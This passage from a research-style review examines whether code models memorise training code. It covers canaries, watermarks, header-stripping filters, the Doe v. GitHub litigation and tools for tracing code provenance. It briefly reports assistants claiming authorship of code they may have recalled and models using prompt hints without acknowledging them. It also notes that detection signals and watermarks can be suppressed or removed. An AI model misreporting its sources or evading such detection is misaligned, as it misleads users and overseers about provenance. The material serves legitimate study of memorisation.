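In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much models depend on such familiarity. They disguised the benchmark's projects by rewording the reports, renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting code near the bug. Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite", for example. The programs still worked the same way, but the share of tasks solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models, and renaming lowered it more than any other single change. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead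 of 37 to reach the same fix.

The researchers included a control that many of these studies lack. They applied the same disguise to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model solved 17.27% of them both with and without it. This suggests that the disguise doesn't make unfamiliar tasks harder. But 17.27% is only 19 tasks. A drop in the same proportion as on the benchmark would have been four or five tasks, which could easily disappear by chance.

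Chen and colleagues also had experts judge what models could recall before the models saw any files. Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the benchmark tasks, and on more than 18% the recall included details of the fix or its tests. The 18% figure is more convincing because the larger one includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which Liang and colleagues' results suggest is often possible by guessing.

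### Canaries and copyright traps

Most of the difficulties so far arise because nobody knows what the model would have written without the file. An author can solve this problem in advance by planting a *canary* in a document. This is a unique random string whose later appearance in a model's output shows that the document was in the training data. Mapmakers have long done something similar by adding fictitious streets to catch copyists.

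Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, turn the idea into a statistical test. The author draws a random string, adds it to many documents before publishing them and keeps a record of how it was drawn. Later, the author measures the model's loss on the planted string and on thousands of other strings drawn in the same way:

p = share of the other strings with a lower loss than the planted one.

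For a model that never saw the documents, the planted string is no different from the unused ones, so p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the author claims a detection only when p is below 0.001, the false alarm rate is at most one in a thousand. A counterfactual comparison would need a second model trained without the documents, but here the unused strings serve as the baseline, so nobody has to retrain anything.

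This limits false alarms, but the test can still miss a document that was in the training data. Wei and colleagues studied how often a string must occur to be detected, using hashes (long strings that a program calculates from other data) already present in StackExchange posts. In BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, they could reliably detect hashes that appeared at least 90 times in the training data. An identifier that occurs in one file would probably go unnoticed, so the 1% in the earlier table is optimistic for it. In their experiments with small models, adding the string to more than about 200 documents did little more to improve detection. A project with a few hundred files could therefore put the same random string in every licence header.

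Smaller models need much more repetition. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted invented sequences into thousands of public-domain books and had a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on them from scratch. Because they assigned the sequences at random, any difference in detection must come from the sequences or from chance. Repeating short and medium-length sequences 100 times in a book did not improve detection. Sequences of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times reached an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.748, so even then the test would rank a planted sequence below an unused one about a quarter of the time. Less predictable sequences were easier to detect, with an AUC of around 0.8, compared with 0.65 for the most predictable.

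Removing duplicates from the training data can also remove the traps. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore proposes planting slightly different versions of a sequence. Other methods avoid conspicuous strings altogether:

- *STAMP Your Content* (2025) has authors create several rewordings of a document, each with a different hidden statistical pattern, and publish only one. A model that consistently prefers the published version has probably trained on it.
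- Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, plant plausible facts about something that doesn't exist. The author can later ask the model about it in plain language, which works without access to its probabilities. The planted facts survived further training in their experiments.
- *DuCodeMark* (2026) hides a pattern in the style of the code itself. In tests on three code models, most of the p-values for models trained on marked code were below 10⁻⁵.

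A company that doesn't want to be caught can look for such marks. *DeCoMa* (2025) describes a method for finding and removing hidden watermarks in code datasets. A random string in a header is even easier to remove, because a developer who strips all leading comments deletes it without looking for it.

Benchmark authors instead use canary strings to let AI companies filter the benchmark out of their training data. OpenAI recommends strict filtering by these strings. If a model reproduces one anyway, text containing it got through the filter. That text could be the benchmark itself or a web page that quotes the string to explain its purpose, so the canary's author should keep at least one string secret.

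### Traces of how developers prepared the data

Some traces are clearer evidence of a step in preparing the training data than of a particular file. In the StarCoder output with the cryptocurrency addresses, for example, the altered email suggests that the model learned the text from the cleaned dataset rather than directly from GitHub. A change made in only one copy of a text is better evidence of the model's source than anything all the copies share.

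Placeholders can also be evidence about the training data. If a company replaces every name in its training data with the same marker, the model may write that marker after the word "Copyright". An unusual marker would be good evidence that the model trained on data cleaned by that method. An ordinary blank proves little, because people write those too. The Apache licence, for example, includes a sample notice with brackets where the year and the owner's name should go. Other companies can train on a public dataset after somebody has cleaned it, so the marker may identify the dataset but not who cleaned it.

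Traces can also suggest that a model trained on another model's output. Suppose a model from a different company ends its commit messages with Claude Code's default line crediting Claude as co-author. When Claude Code was new, this would have been fairly strong evidence that the company had trained on text generated by Claude. As the line spreads, it becomes weaker evidence that the company deliberately collected Claude's output, because the line now appears in many public commits and any company that trains on recent GitHub data will pick it up.

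Second-hand traces make it harder to find the original author. The OCaml pull request is public and has Shinwell's name at the top of files that Claude mostly wrote. A later model could learn the name and the code together from it. An investigator who found both in that model's output might wrongly conclude that Shinwell wrote the code it was trained on.

### What an investigator would need

Access to the training data would help an investigator most. Searching it for the file, its forks and its near-copies would make most of the statistics unnecessary. For Claude or ChatGPT, this would take the company's cooperation or a court order. An index of public code is a poor substitute because it can show that a passage was available but not that the company trained on it. The investigator would also have to decide before searching how much overlap counts, or the two sides could interpret the same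 results differently.

Without the training data, the investigator needs matched controls, which are files the model can't have seen but that otherwise resemble the disputed ones. Later files from the same project are a good choice if they have similar lengths and as many comments. It also helps to run a crude test that uses only length and the number of comments. If the crude test separates the two groups as well as the membership test does, the membership test's result isn't evidence about training.

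The acceptable error rate depends on the accusation. TraWiC's false alarm rate for single files is 28.4%, so it would flag about 284 of 1,000 files that the model was not trained on. The investigator should also choose the traces before looking at the output. If someone checks 1,000 developers' names against a model's output, and each name has a 1% chance of a coincidental match, they should expect about ten matches even if the model was trained on none of those developers' work.

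If an agent wrote the code, the investigator should check the session logs first. If they show that the agent read the file during the task, the trace is no longer useful evidence about training. If the logs are complete and the file does not appear in them, the investigator can repeat the request without tools and count how often the trace returns. The ratio also requires the same count from a control model that was not trained on the file, if one exists.

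## What a missing notice shows, and how US courts have treated it

The absence of a stray notice is very weak evidence that AI-written code is original. Suppose a model puts a stray notice on 10% of the files in which it has copied code and on 2% of its other files. (Nobody has measured these rates.) The likelihood ratio for copying, given a file without a notice, is 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. If 5% of all the model's files contain copied code, then 4.6% of the files without a notice also contain it.

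Copied code can lack a notice for ordinary reasons. The notice is usually at the top of a file, and a model may reproduce only a function from the middle. Some projects keep their licence terms in a separate file. A model that reproduces a program's logic but not its wording is unlikely to include the header, and some assistants are instructed not to add headers. Developers also often delete headers from training data, so in many cases the model may never have been trained on the notice.

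### Headers deleted before training

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) describe one such filter in *LLaMA*, the paper on Meta's first model of that name. Code from GitHub made up 4.5% of the training mix. Meta kept only projects under the Apache, BSD and MIT licences, discarded files that looked low-quality, and used regular expressions (search patterns for text) to remove boilerplate such as headers. The paper does not report how many files this changed, and it gives no reason for removing the headers except that they are boilerplate.

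Attribution is the main condition of all three licences, and Meta deleted the part of each file that usually contains it. It is still unclear whether Meta broke the licences, because the condition applies to people who distribute the software, and whether a trained model counts as a copy of the software is disputed.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *OpenCoder* how they prepared the data for an open family of code models. They found copyright notices at the start of more than 15% of the code files and removed them because they considered them highly repetitive, irrelevant to programming and possibly harmful to the model's performance. This is a sensible engineering reason, since models memorize repeated text most readily.

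Deleting a header from a training file removes the header's tokens from the loss, but the program's tokens still count. A model can therefore memorize the program word for word without learning from that file whose it was. A later instruction to credit sources can't recover the deleted name, though the model might have learned it elsewhere, such as from the project's documentation or a copy that the filter missed.

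Such filters also make stray notices harder to interpret. If two models copy equally often but only one was trained on files with headers, a reviewer will see more stray notices in that model's output and may wrongly conclude that the other model is safer.

### Tim Davis's sparse matrices

The best-known complaint about code without its notice came from Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University. Davis wrote CSparse, a small LGPL-licensed C library for sparse matrices. These matrices are mostly zeros, so programs can save memory by storing only the nonzero entries.

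In October 2022 Davis wrote on Twitter that Copilot "emits large chunks of my copyrighted code", without attribution or the LGPL licence. The prompt "sparse matrix transpose, cs_" had produced his function cs_transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Davis posted his version and Copilot's side by side, and said that Copilot's setting to block suggestions matching public code was on.

Alex Graveley, who had led the creation of Copilot, replied that the two versions were similar but different, and suggested that anyone who could automatically tell when one program derives from another should patent the method. The differences may explain why the filter let the code through, since a filter that looks for matching text can miss a copy with small changes, but they don't explain the resemblance. Programmers have few choices in the usual method of transposing such a matrix, which is to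 count the entries in each row, add up the counts to find where each row begins, and move the entries into place. Two independent versions would share those steps, but would be much less likely to share the names of variables and helper functions, the order of the checks and the wording of the comments.

Davis's prompt was also leading, since "cs_" is the prefix of CSparse's functions. Like the Quake example, it shows what Copilot could reproduce but gives little evidence of how often it did so. But a programmer who uses CSparse might well type the same words.

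The notice may be missing for a reason other than deletion. In CSparse releases of that period, the file containing cs_transpose had no licence header. It opened with a line that loads the library's shared definitions, and the licence terms were in separate files. A model could therefore have reproduced the whole file without including the LGPL terms.

### The claim in Doe v. GitHub

Less than three weeks after Davis's complaint, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in a federal court in California. They had published code on GitHub under open-source licences, and they alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced such code without the authors' names, copyright notices or licence terms. US law calls these details *copyright management information*.

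The suit relied on section 1202(b) of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The section forbids intentionally removing or altering this information, and distributing copies of a work knowing that somebody has removed the information without permission. In a civil case, the defendant must also have known, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the act would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Venable (2024).

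An author who can prove a violation may claim between $2,500 and $25,000 for each one without showing any financial loss. In the original complaint, the plaintiffs assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one suggestion that omitted the name, the notice and the terms. They counted each omission as a separate violation of the section, so there would be 3.6 million violations, and the defendants would owe $9 billion at the $2,500 minimum.

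The digital rights group EFF (2025) pointed out that the programmers did not claim that the generated code infringed their copyright. Many open-source developers would have found an infringement claim harder to bring, because the owner of a US work must register it before suing and the defendants could argue fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission.

In June 2024 the trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed the DMCA claim for the last time. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024), Tigar held that the claim requires identical copies and that the programmers had not plausibly alleged any. Other trial courts had rejected this "identicality" requirement, so Tigar let the programmers appeal that question before the rest of the case ended.

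### Why the programmers could sue

Federal courts in the United States hear a case only if the plaintiffs have *standing*, meaning that the defendant's conduct has injured them or is likely to. This is hard to show when the claimed injury is a suggestion that a model might make to a stranger. In 2024, a New York judge dismissed a similar suit by the news site Raw Story against OpenAI for lack of standing.

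The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the GitHub case in February 2026. Courthouse News' *AI companies urge Ninth Circuit to make copyright decisions clear* reports that Judge Eric Miller asked for a "nonspeculative, realistic possibility" that Copilot would reproduce the plaintiff programmers' own code without attribution. GitHub's lawyer, Chris Cariello, answered that this had never happened to the programmers and never would. Their lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, said the necessary evidence was in the GitHub repositories that contained their code.

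According to the court staff's summary of the opinion, the panel sided with the programmers on this point, finding that they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. The complaint, as Miller (2026) describes it in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, gives examples of Copilot reproducing the plaintiffs' code "essentially verbatim" and alleges that identical copies become more likely as the model grows. An earlier version of the complaint explained that in one example, Copilot was given a plaintiff's first complete test and the name of the second, and offered to finish the second with the plaintiff's own code.

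That standard is easy to meet, because at this stage judges take the facts alleged in a complaint as true. The panel did not find that Copilot copies often, and an example in which somebody supplies the first half of a file wouldn't show that it does. Even at the low rate in GitHub's 2021 study, Copilot would reproduce many passages for its millions of users, though very few would come from any one programmer's work.

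### New works and removed notices

The programmers nevertheless lost. In the decision of 16 September 2026, Miller held that Copilot does not "remove or alter" copyright management information from a copy of an existing work. By the programmers' own account, the model learns statistical patterns from code and uses them to predict the most likely completion of a prompt. The panel concluded that the result is a new work that never contained the information. *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes a passage from the opinion explaining that somebody who creates a new work without a notice cannot be said to have "removed" or "altered" anything.

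The panel thus based its decision on what the defendants had done to a notice, rather than on how closely the two pieces of code matched. By then no one was strongly defending a strict identicality rule. The programmers argued that the defendants had conceded the point, and at the hearing Lisa Blatt, for OpenAI, asked the judges not to "just fix half the problem" by addressing only identicality. OpenAI also wanted the court to state clearly that the DMCA gives authors no general right to attribution.

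CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) notes that, under the ruling, a close resemblance can still be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed a notice. CCIA, a technology trade association, filed a brief for the defendants, so it had no obvious motive to stress this limit on the ruling. If a generated file matched an original down to its misspelt comments, a court might infer that somebody had taken the original and cut off its header. It could not infer this merely from a resemblance and a missing header.

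The programmers' argument is most persuasive when the output is verbatim. An author whose function appears without their name loses the same credit whether a person deleted the notice or a model never wrote it. In the *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2025), the programmers also warned that under an identicality rule anyone could strip notices with impunity by making "just one cosmetic change". The publishers' association STM supported them with a similar argument about how easy it is to alter text slightly.

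The defendants replied that the statute forbids an act. "Stripping is an act," Cariello told the judges, and the programmers had to allege how it happened. A person who memorized a function and typed it out without the notice might infringe the copyright, but would not have removed anything from a copy. If leaving out a notice were enough, almost any claim that one work copies another could become a DMCA claim, with damages for every copy. The panel declined to treat omission alone as enough. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the result on behalf of EFF, which had filed a brief making the same argument.

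The reply fits the wording of the statute better, because "remove" is an odd verb for text that was never in the document. But the programmers' warning about cosmetic changes still matters, even though the panel chose a different test. An author may see only the output, which by itself seldom shows whether a notice disappeared from a copy or was never written.

### The theory about training data

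The programmers also argued that the defendants copied whole files, stripped out the notices and used the files to train Copilot. Their appeal brief opens with this claim, which is called the *input theory* to distinguish it from the *output theory* about Copilot's suggestions. The word "remove" fits the input theory much better, because a filter like Meta's or OpenCoder's literally deletes a notice from a copy of an existing file.

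The panel refused to consider the input theory because it found that the programmers had forfeited it by raising it too late. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that they had not given the court sufficient notice that they wished to pursue it. Vaughan-Nichols quotes the opinion's statement that the "complaint is not about training. It just isn't." The ruling therefore doesn't protect developers who delete headers, and other plaintiffs can still sue over the deletion.

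The plaintiffs would need to show that the deletion took place. At the hearing, Panuccio said that the defendants had trained their programs "to ignore or remove" the information. GitHub's 2021 study found that the early training data still contained a very large number of copies of the GPL, which is some evidence that the defendants had not deleted the information from it. Later models may have had different filters, which OpenAI does not publish.

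Plaintiffs would also have to satisfy the second condition, about infringement. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors alleged that Meta had removed copyright notices from books before training its Llama models on them. Judge Vince Chhabria let the claim proceed in March 2025. He found it a reasonable, if not particularly strong, inference that Meta had removed the notices to keep Llama from reproducing them and so revealing what it had been trained on. Three months later, he ruled that Meta's training was fair use on the evidence in that case. The DMCA claim then failed too, because there was no infringement for the missing notices to conceal.

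If other courts follow this reasoning, the legality of deleting headers will depend largely on the legality of training. OpenCoder's stated reason, that notices are repetitive and irrelevant, would help a defendant but might not be enough, because liability under section 1202(b) depends on what the defendant had grounds to know as well as what the defendant intended. Artists have made similar claims with little success so far. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed an artist's claim about notices on artworks but allowed the artist to amend it.

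### False notices on new code

The name in the OCaml pull request raises the reverse problem, because the model added a notice that nobody had asked for. Section 1202(a) of the DMCA, which covers false copyright management information, applies only to people who provide or distribute it knowing that it is false and intending to induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement. Section 1202(a) requires more than the reasonable grounds to know that are enough for a civil claim under section 1202(b).

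The OCaml case is hard to fit to this section. If Claude or Codex wrote the files without drawing on Mark Shinwell's code, the name was false, but there was no infringement to hide. If the files derived from Shinwell's work, there may have been an infringement, but the name was more or less true. Reymont also said that he hadn't questioned the name, which suggests carelessness rather than knowledge. A contributor who kept the name after the reviewers had asked about it would have had trouble pleading ignorance, but would still have lacked the intent.

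The Copilot version of the Quake function comes closer, since a notice with the wrong name and weaker terms could well hide an infringement. However, liability would depend on what a person or company knew and intended, and a user who had never seen the Quake source would have neither the knowledge nor the intent. A user who recognised the function and kept the notice because its terms were convenient would be in a much worse position.

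The table compares these situations under US law. The third row is an inference from the ruling, which concerned a model's suggestions rather than an agent working with files.

| What happens | Most relevant law | What an author would find hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A developer deletes headers before training | Section 1202(b) | That the developer had grounds to know this would aid or conceal infringement |
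| A model writes out recalled code without its notice | Infringement or breach of the licence, but not section 1202(b) in the Ninth Circuit | That the model copied protected code, and that fair use doesn't apply |
| An agent copies an existing file into a project and drops the header | Section 1202(b) | That somebody intended the removal |
| A model puts a stranger's name above code | Section 1202(a) | That somebody knew the name was false and meant to aid or conceal infringement |

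An agent's session log could show which row applies. If it shows that the agent opened a file and wrote it elsewhere without the first ten lines, which contained the notice, the argument that won *Doe v. GitHub* would be much weaker, because there was an existing copy with a notice. A person who deletes a notice from generated code faces a similar question if the code below it turns out to be a copy.

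### What the ruling leaves open

Two claims for breach of contract remain before the trial court, where the programmers argue that the defendants broke the licence terms under which the programmers had published their code. Duane O'Brien, executive director of the Open Source Initiative, told Vaughan-Nichols that the Ninth Circuit had answered "a narrow question about one provision of the DMCA", and had not decided whether the defendants honoured the licences. The defendants might answer that they needed no licence because training is fair use, which would bring copyright law back into the contract dispute.

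Karen Sandler, who heads the Software Freedom Conservancy, also warned against reading too much into the decision, and noted that generating code may still be infringement. Nobody had asked the panel to rule on that. It also did not decide whether training on public code is fair use, or how much of a program a model must reproduce before the output counts as a copy.

The ruling is also in some tension with the research on memorization. The panel called Copilot's output new because the complaint described a system that predicts likely completions, but that description is just as accurate when a model reproduces a training file word for word. If courts treat some models as containing copies of works, as Lemley and Cooper expect, a future plaintiff could allege that a company deleted the notice from a file, that the model's weights hold a copy of what was left, and that the output is a further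 copy. Under that theory, the company would be distributing copies from which it had removed the notice. To prove this, the plaintiff would need the company's filters and training data, and tests showing that the model had memorized that file.

The decision binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit. The circuit covers nine western states, including California and Washington, where the three defendants are based. Courts elsewhere may read the section differently.

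## Whether an assistant can tell where its code came from

To credit the author of recalled code, a programmer has to know that the model recalled it and who wrote it. The obvious way to find out is to ask the assistant. To answer well, the assistant has to recognise that the passage is recalled and name its source and licence. These are separate abilities, and a model could have only one. It might treat a passage as familiar without being able to say who wrote it, or name the right licence only because most code of that kind has it.

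Both are much easier if an agent copied the code from a file it opened during the task, because the file's path and header are then in the model's context.

### How LiCoEval identifies copied code

The main test of whether models can name a licence is *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2025. *LiCoEval* uses the idea of "striking similarity" from US copyright law to recognise copied code without the training data. If two works are so alike that nobody could have created the second independently, a court can infer copying without other evidence that the copier had access to the first.

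To turn this into a measurable standard, they used WizardCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters and public training data. They picked 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 that the model had not seen, and had it write the body of each function from the lines above it. After comparing the two groups, they called an output strikingly similar if it met four conditions:

- The original function's body has more than 10 lines.
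- The original has a cyclomatic complexity above 3, which means that it contains several branches or loops.
- The two texts score above 0.6 on at least one of three similarity measures.
- At least one comment is identical.

In the first test, 24 outputs met the standard, all for functions from the training data. The researchers then repeated the test with 20,000 new functions and added a second model, Poro-34B. In that test 33 outputs met the standard, again all for functions from the training data. Five developers and three software lawyers examined these 33 pairs without knowing their origin, and on average each ruled out independent creation in 32 of them.

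The standard rarely produces false positives, at least with these two models. There were none in 20,000 fresh outputs for unseen functions, so the rate is below about 0.015%, with 95% confidence. A more capable model can predict more code from context, so it may produce coincidental matches more often. Because the standard is so strict, it also misses a lot of copying. For example, a recalled function with no comments can never qualify, however exact the copy.

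### How often models named the right licence

The benchmark consists of 4,187 Python functions from files with a licence in the header. The functions are widely copied, with half coming from files that appear in at least 54 projects. Each model wrote the function bodies, and whenever the result was strikingly similar to the original, the researchers asked the model for the licence.

| Model | Strikingly similar outputs | Right licence, permissive code | Right licence, copyleft code |
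|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral-22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 (0.98%) | 62% of 39 | 0 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29 (0.69%) | 81% of 26 | 0 of 3 |
| WizardCoder-Python-13B | 27 (0.64%) | 4% of 26 | 0 of 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25 (0.60%) | 82% of 22 | 0 of 3 |
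| Qwen2-7B | 20 (0.48%) | 95% of 20 | – |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 17 (0.41%) | 24% of 17 | – |
| StarCoder2-15B | 13 (0.31%) | 23% of 13 | – |
| CodeGemma-7B | 3 (0.07%) | 33% of 3 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 (0.02%) | 0% of 1 | – |
| GLM-4-9B | 0 | – | – |

Together, the models produced only 25 outputs that were strikingly similar to copyleft code. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the right licence for any of them, and it did so twice. Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies filter their models' answers to avoid acknowledging copyleft sources.

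A simpler explanation is that the three GPT models guessed the most common licence. Of the 3,073 permissively licensed functions in the benchmark, 2,596 are under the Apache 2.0 licence. A model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would therefore be right about 84% of the time on permissive code and never on copyleft code, which is almost exactly how the GPT models scored. This doesn't prove that they guessed, and the functions they reproduced may have had a different mix of licences. But a score of 85% is poor evidence that a model knows where a particular function came from. Claude's correct copyleft answers are better evidence, though there were only two.

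According to the paper, the prompts included the file's header comment, so a model could have read the licence there unless the researchers had removed it first. But the shortest prompts had only two lines, too few for most licence headers, and DeepSeek's complete failure also suggests that the licence usually wasn't in the prompt.

The leading models' rates of 1% to 2% were measured on popular functions with the original opening lines supplied, so they are probably higher than in ordinary work. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier. There appears to be no published rerun on 2026 models, which are much better at programming and may cite sources differently.

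Models may have difficulty identifying the licence of a piece of code partly because the licence header comes first in a source file. Training therefore teaches them to predict the code from the licence, but not the reverse.

### Asking an assistant for its sources

An assistant with web search can look for a source instead of remembering one. Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025) tested this with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Google's Gemini in *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* They asked for short pieces of code in six programming languages and left out results so simple that anyone might have written them. Two people then checked each link to see whether the generated code probably came from there.

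Bing Copilot supplied at least one such link in 115 of 175 tasks (66%), and Gemini did so in 11 of 173 (6%). These counts follow from the paper's table; its abstract gives 28% for Gemini, which appears to be a different measure. Many of the other links were useless. For Python and JavaScript tasks, Bing Copilot returned 43 links to Getty Images, a stock photo agency.

The wording of the request also mattered. When the researchers typed "Give me the sources", the model often replied with something like "The code snippet I provided is written by me". That reply isn't evidence that the code was original, because a model can write it whether or not it has recalled the code. Asking where to find "more information" produced more links.

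In one case, Bing Copilot's code for writing an HTML file contained the address of a page on GeeksforGeeks, a tutorial site. One of the suggested links led to an identical snippet on that site, the likely source of the code.

### Whether a model can report its own recall

Without a search, an assistant's answer depends on whether it can report what happened inside it. While a model writes, it computes *activations*, the intermediate values in its network, for every token, and these remain available for later answers in the same conversation. If somebody pastes the finished code into a new conversation, the model has only the text. The attribution analysis Reymont requested in the OCaml case would have had the same limitation if the AI started from the finished files.

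Research on such self-reports, often called introspection, has had mixed results. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another experiment, Lindsey planted a concept in a model's activations, and the model named it in some trials.

Other results are less encouraging. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' stated judgements about sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. The survey also describes tests in which models used hints planted in the prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their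 written reasoning. A model may likewise use recalled code without mentioning it.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) offers a possible way to check self-reports. After being trained to make choices that followed a hidden preference, some models could accurately state that preference without being trained to do so. In those models, the computations behind the choice and the report were more alike than in models that reported wrongly. A similar comparison might show whether a model's statement that it had recalled some code was connected to how it wrote the code, though none of these experiments tested that.

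### Signs of recall in probabilities and activations

A developer could also look for signs of recall without asking the model. The easiest sign to measure is the probability the model assigned to the text, but this is high for predictable text as well as memorized text. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) searched the training data for passages to which a model had assigned high probability. Only about 20% matched few enough documents for a person to review. The rest either had no exact match or matched too many documents to trace.

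One correction is to ask how much the preceding text raises the probability of the passage. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* uses the ratio

P(s | p) / P(s),

where p is the opening of a text and s is its continuation. An ordinary sentence that could follow many openings gets a low ratio. High ratios went to passages with web addresses, unusual formatting or niche subjects, but also to boilerplate such as companies' terms and conditions. A standard licence would probably score high too, without pointing to any one file.

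Even if an assistant could always tell when it was repeating training data, the text would often have many possible sources. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) looked at outputs from Comma, an open model, that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from its training data. When the prompts were specific, the first 50 tokens of the longest match appeared only once in the training data for 18% of these outputs, and at least 100 times for 29%.

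Activations may be more informative than probabilities. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to distinguish memorized passages from paraphrases in the same style. For example, it paired the opening of the MIT licence with a text beginning "Permission is explicitly denied". The paper then tested the probe on a memorized passage left out of its training, so the probe could succeed only by detecting something that memorized passages have in common.

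It did so in all three models tested, Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B. Any two texts differ somehow, so Rupa and Andy subtracted the accuracy of a probe trained to separate two sets of paraphrases that the model had not memorized. The remaining advantage averaged 19 to 35 percentage points across the models' layers.

Some of this advantage does not come from memory. An untrained Pythia-70M with random weights still had an average advantage of 19 points, compared with 32 for the trained model under the same conditions. The difference was clearer in individual layers. The trained model's advantage peaked at 64 points in the fourth layer, while the random model's peaked in the first layer and had vanished by the last.

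The signal also seems to accompany recitation without causing it. When the researchers removed it from the fourth layer, the probe's advantage there fell from 64 points to 16, but the model recited almost as well as before. A company that trained a model to suppress the signal could therefore weaken the detector without reducing copying.

These probes were tested on a few dozen passages at most, many of them famous. A function from a single repository would be much harder to detect, and the probe wouldn't identify its author. But it could still trigger a search for the source. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's activations and a calibrated gate to determine when to steer the model away from verbatim reproduction. An assistant could use the same kind of gate to start the search. Only the developer could build this for Claude or ChatGPT,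 since outsiders don't have access to the activations.

### How Copilot checks for public code

Code referencing compares generated code with an index of public code, so it doesn't depend on what the model can report. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company's first version was a filter that let developers block any Copilot suggestion of at least 150 characters that matched public code, ignoring whitespace. If Tim Davis was right that the filter was on when Copilot produced his sparse matrix code that year, it missed at least one close resemblance.

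According to GitHub, Copilot now compares a suggestion and the surrounding code (about 150 characters, or perhaps three or four lines) with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. If it finds a match, it either discards the suggestion or shows the addresses of the matching files and any licence it found, depending on which the user has chosen. GitHub expects matches in less than 1% of suggestions.

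The check has several gaps. In the editor, Copilot gives references only for suggestions the programmer accepts unaltered. The index excludes private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months.

Agents have less protection than the original completion tool. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) announced in February that the company's background agent would highlight matches in its session logs, with links to the original code. Even if an organisation has chosen to block matching code, the agent writes it anyway and records the match in the log, so somebody has to read the log to find it.

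The documentation also shows that a match can be weak evidence of where code came from. GitHub suggests that users test the feature by asking for FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that prints numbers and replaces some of them with words. One sample log lists two matching files, one with no known licence and the other under the GPL. Thousands of people have written this program in nearly the same way, so the match gives no reason to think that the code came from the GPL file.

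This system works poorly for stray notices, because a copyright line is usually shorter than 150 characters and the full MIT licence would match a huge number of repositories.

### CodeGenLink

Some of the researchers who tested Bing Copilot and Gemini then built a tool that searches beyond GitHub. *CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) describes this tool, an extension for Copilot. It uses a language model with web search to find pages related to the generated code, extracts the code from those pages, and discards any that isn't similar enough. For the remaining links, it looks for a licence in the repository or on the page, or applies the website's general policy.

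They tested it on 201 programming tasks in Java and Python. Precision, the share of displayed links that reviewers judged correct, depended on the similarity measure. With a clone detector, it was 88% to 90% at the loosest setting and 100% at the strictest. Comparing the words in the code was less reliable, with 58% precision at the loosest setting on one of the two sets of tasks.

The tool is less complete than these figures suggest. Before filtering, the search returned 541 links, and reviewers considered only 43 of them highly relevant. Those 43 links belonged to 37 pieces of code, so the tool found a likely origin for about 18% of the tasks. The researchers couldn't measure how many origins it missed, because nobody knows the true sources of the generated code. Some of the code may have had no single source.

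The licence step was more reliable when it produced an answer. The tool found a licence for 240 of the 541 links, and 223 of these were right. Many of the links where it found none led to blogs and tutorials with no clear terms. CodeGenLink also can't tell whether the code on a web page was itself written by AI, perhaps from the same original, and this problem will probably grow with time.

### Searching the training data

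Searching the model's own training data would avoid some of this uncertainty, but carefully comparing code with billions of files is slow. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) propose a two-stage search called HybridSourceTracker in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*.

In the first stage, a small neural network converts the generated code into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that similar code gets similar numbers. A database uses these to find the 100 closest training files quickly. The second stage compares each of those files with the generated code in detail by *fingerprinting*, which selects short overlapping pieces of each text and counts how many the two share. Renaming a variable removes some of the shared pieces but leaves the others.

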